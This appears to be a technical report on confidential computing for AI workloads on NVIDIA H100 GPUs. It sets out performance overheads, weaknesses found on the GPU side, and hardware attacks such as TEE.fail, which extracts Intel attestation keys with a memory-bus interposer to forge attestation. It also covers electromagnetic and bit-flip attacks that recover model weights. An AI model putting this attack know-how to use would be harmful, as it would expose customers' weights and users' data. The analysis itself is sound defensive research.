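| Workload | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, one GPU, standard SGLang | 34% to 39% |
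| 72-billion-parameter model, one GPU, patched SGLang | Median 1.2%, at most 6.5% |
| 229-billion-parameter model, four GPUs, patched SGLang | 1.5% |
| The same model, eight GPUs | About 3% |
| The same model, eight GPUs, answers of 256 tokens | 14% |
| Training, eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |

With several GPUs, the slowdown also depends on how much they communicate, since encryption reduces NVLink's speed by 10% to 18%. The slowdown is greatest for short answers, because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while processing the prompt and then generate few tokens to offset that delay.

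Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low overhead figures, and they tested only one machine. But they changed only the confidential mode between paired runs, and they published both good and bad results. An operator should expect to lose a few percent of throughput after careful tuning and perhaps a third without it.

### The cost when weights or KV cache keep moving

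These low figures do not apply to a model too large for the GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured 51.6 GB a second for ordinary copies from host to GPU. With confidential computing, they report about 10 GB a second in one test and 3.5 in another, and do not explain the difference.

The bottleneck is encryption on the CPU, where the current software uses only one core at a time for each GPU. Adding threads slowed copies to the GPU, from 10.2 GB a second to 5.4 GB a second with 16 threads.

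The researchers say this slowdown matters only when a model loads, because the weights and the KV cache then stay on the GPU. With offloading, they do not. The two offloading examples from the beginning of this report would take roughly:

| Data copied from the host | Ordinary, 51.6 GB/s | Confidential, 10 GB/s | Confidential, 3.5 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| KV cache of a 32,768-token conversation, 10.7 GB | 0.2 seconds | 1.1 seconds | 3.1 seconds |
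| 60 GB of weights, needed for every token | 1.2 seconds | 6 seconds | 17 seconds |

These estimates come from the copying speeds, not from measurements of a running model. They suggest that offloading a KV cache between a user's messages could still be tolerable, but that fetching weights for every token would make a chatbot too slow to use.

Spreading the model over several H100s can also be slow. According to Chrapek and colleagues, separate confidential machines with one GPU each have to send all their traffic through the CPU, at 3 GB a second instead of 40. Intel and AMD are developing extensions for confidential transfers to devices, called TDX Connect and SEV-TIO, to reduce such overhead.

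### What outsiders found on the GPU side

Gu and colleagues examined one H100 from the position of a malicious operator who can read and change everything in unprotected host memory. They studied six paths between the virtual machine and the GPU. NVIDIA had encrypted most of the contents, but often left the information around them exposed:

- **Commands to the GPU System Processor.** The operator can see when the driver sends commands. By changing the markers for the next message, the operator might also make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder them.
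- **Copies through the same processor.** Larger copies take longer, so their timing could reveal their size.
- **Unified virtual memory.** One queue is unprotected. An operator might use it to direct the GPU to false instructions, though a signature check may stop them from running.
- **Clearing memory.** The driver signs its commands to erase GPU memory but does not encrypt them. An operator can read them, and could tamper with the signal that the job is done.
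- **Memory faults.** The operator can see when the GPU records a new fault. Faults are rare, so this reveals little.

The researchers do not report recovering a customer's data through any of these weaknesses. But they could not check the most important path, which carries weights, prompts and GPU kernels, because CUDA's closed libraries manage it. They could only suggest how it ought to work.

The researchers also read the roughly 4.2 million positions in the GPU's main register space from the host. In confidential mode, 1,042 still returned a nonzero value. Nobody outside NVIDIA seems to know what most of these registers do. The researchers asked NVIDIA to explain them and reported all their findings to the company.

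A flaw on the CPU side can undo the GPU's protection too, because the virtual machine holds the session keys and controls the GPU. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen publications on weaknesses in AMD's and Intel's technologies.

Cheaper designs keep only the sensitive part of a model in protected CPU memory and run the rest on an ordinary GPU. Forough and colleagues describe a 2026 attack on one shortcut in such designs. The attack recovered the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in about six minutes. It does not affect NVIDIA's system, which protects the whole model.

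### TEE.fail: reading the host's memory bus

On 28 October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on the CPU half of the system. TEE stands for trusted execution environment, another name for hardware-protected memory. The researchers put an interposer, a circuit board that exposes the electrical signals, between a server's CPU and its DDR5 memory and recorded the encrypted traffic.

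The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). An H100 costs around $30,000. CyberInsider reports that the researchers used second-hand parts and that the attack also needs root access to the host. A malicious operator would have both root access and the opportunity to open the server.

The attack exploits deterministic encryption without breaking it, as Goodin (2025) explains in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. If the CPU writes the same data to the same address twice under the same key, the encrypted version is the same both times. An attacker who knows or can guess what the CPU wrote can build a dictionary of encrypted values and look for them later.

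This is dangerous for the signatures that Intel's processors use in attestation. Each signature involves a new secret number *k*. Anyone can see the two parts of the signature, *r* and *s*, and calculate *z* from the signed message. If *k* leaks even once, the private key *d* follows from:

*d* = (*s* × *k* − *z*) ÷ *r*

(The calculation uses remainders after division by a known large number.) An attacker can watch the memory traffic while the CPU signs and try to recover enough information about *k* to solve this.

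The researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. They also extracted cryptographic keys from virtual machines protected by AMD's SEV-SNP with Ciphertext Hiding, a feature that stops the host's software from reading encrypted memory but does not stop someone from reading the signals on the wires.

### What a stolen CPU key means for the GPU

An operator with a stolen Intel key can sign a report falsely stating that an ordinary virtual machine is protected. The researchers used this method to run AI workloads without protection while passing attestation for NVIDIA's confidential computing, as SecurityWeek also reported.

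The attack did not require breaking the GPU or stealing NVIDIA's keys. The GPU's report can be genuine because it describes the GPU, not whether the virtual machine using it can be trusted. If the driver runs in an unprotected virtual machine, the operator can read the session keys, the weights and the users' text in that machine's memory. The customer still sees two valid reports and has no reason to suspect anything.

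An attacker can also use a stolen key away from the machine it came from. *WireTap*, an earlier attack by some of the same researchers, extracted a signing key from an older Intel system with DDR4 memory in under 45 minutes. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the researchers used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain project, and received a secret that protected its data. They recommended that such networks stop accepting arbitrary machines as trusted.

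The same advice applies to rented GPUs. A customer who accepts any valid attestation is exposed to anyone who has stolen an attestation key. Also checking that the machine belongs to a known provider and sits in a guarded data centre greatly reduces the risk from outsiders, but the customer still has to trust the provider's staff.

### Why the vendors exclude such attacks

Intel (2025) lists its 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon processors and the newer Xeon 6 among those the researchers' method can affect, but says physical attacks of this type are outside its threat model. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD does not plan a fix because such attacks are outside its threat model too.

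Overhead probably explains much of this. To encrypt the same data differently each time, the CPU must store a value that changes with every write. An 8-byte counter for every 64 bytes of memory, for example, would take up 12.5% more space. The CPU would also have to read and update the counters and protect them from tampering. The Hacker News reports that software countermeasures would probably be expensive too, and that nobody was known to have used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

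Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a company that mainly fears hackers or a compromised hypervisor. It is harder to defend when the product is sold on the promise that customers need not trust the operator, because the operator has physical access to the hardware. Goodin reports criticism that vendors promote these products for exposed locations, such as the edge of a network, while excluding the physical attacks most likely there.

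NVIDIA's threat model, as Gu and colleagues describe it, includes an operator with physical access who intercepts traffic between the CPU and the GPU. Because the GPU relies on the CPU's protection, a customer gets only the weaker of the CPU's and GPU's guarantees.

### Electromagnetic emissions

An attacker near a chip can also learn about a model without touching the memory bus. Electric currents in the chip produce weak electromagnetic signals that vary with the calculation. Memory encryption does not prevent this, because the chip has to decrypt the numbers before it can use them.

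*BarraCUDA* recovered neural network weights from NVIDIA's Jetson, a family of small computers for devices such as robots and cameras. *TPUXtract* attacked Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator for similar uses. It recovered the model's structure, such as the type and size of each layer, but not its weights. An attacker who knows the structure could train a similar model but would still need suitable data.

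Both attacks require recording signals from the chip with a nearby probe while it runs. The models attacked were also far smaller than those behind modern chatbots. A data-centre GPU does many more calculations at once, under a large cooler and next to other noisy equipment, which should make the signals much harder to separate. These attacks are a more immediate concern for companies that sell devices containing a valuable model.

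### Co-tenants, driver flaws and flipped bits

Confidential computing is designed mainly to keep out the operator and the host's software. It protects against other attackers only where its design happens to block the method they use.

According to Chrapek and colleagues, the H100's confidential mode does not support MIG, so a customer gets the whole GPU. Attacks like PAGE404 require the attacker to share a GPU with the victim, which this prevents. The system is also designed to clear GPU memory before the next customer arrives. But confidential computing is not guaranteed to prevent leaks through timing. Asad and Grunseid note that NVIDIA restricts some precise timers and profiling tools in this mode to limit such leaks, though they could still time their own programs with another GPU clock. There seems to be no published test of PAGE404 or similar attacks against confidential computing.

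When a virtual machine has its own GPU driver, a flaw in that driver mainly endangers the customer who runs it, with or without confidential computing. But under confidential computing, the driver must also withstand attacks by the operator, who controls the shared memory from which the driver reads messages. NVIDIA encrypts the messages' contents, but Gu and colleagues found that the headers, including the number of pieces in a message, remain in plain text. GPUBreach took over an ordinary host through a false count of this kind. Nobody appears to have reported whether the driver's checks stop a similar attack in confidential mode.

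The H100 does not encrypt its memory, so a bit flip that got past error correction could still change a weight or a page table. GPUBreach used an altered page table to reach host memory. Confidential mode should block that step, because it allows the GPU's computing units to use only the protected region. This conclusion is drawn from the design and not from an experiment, since GPUBreach left confidential computing as an open question.
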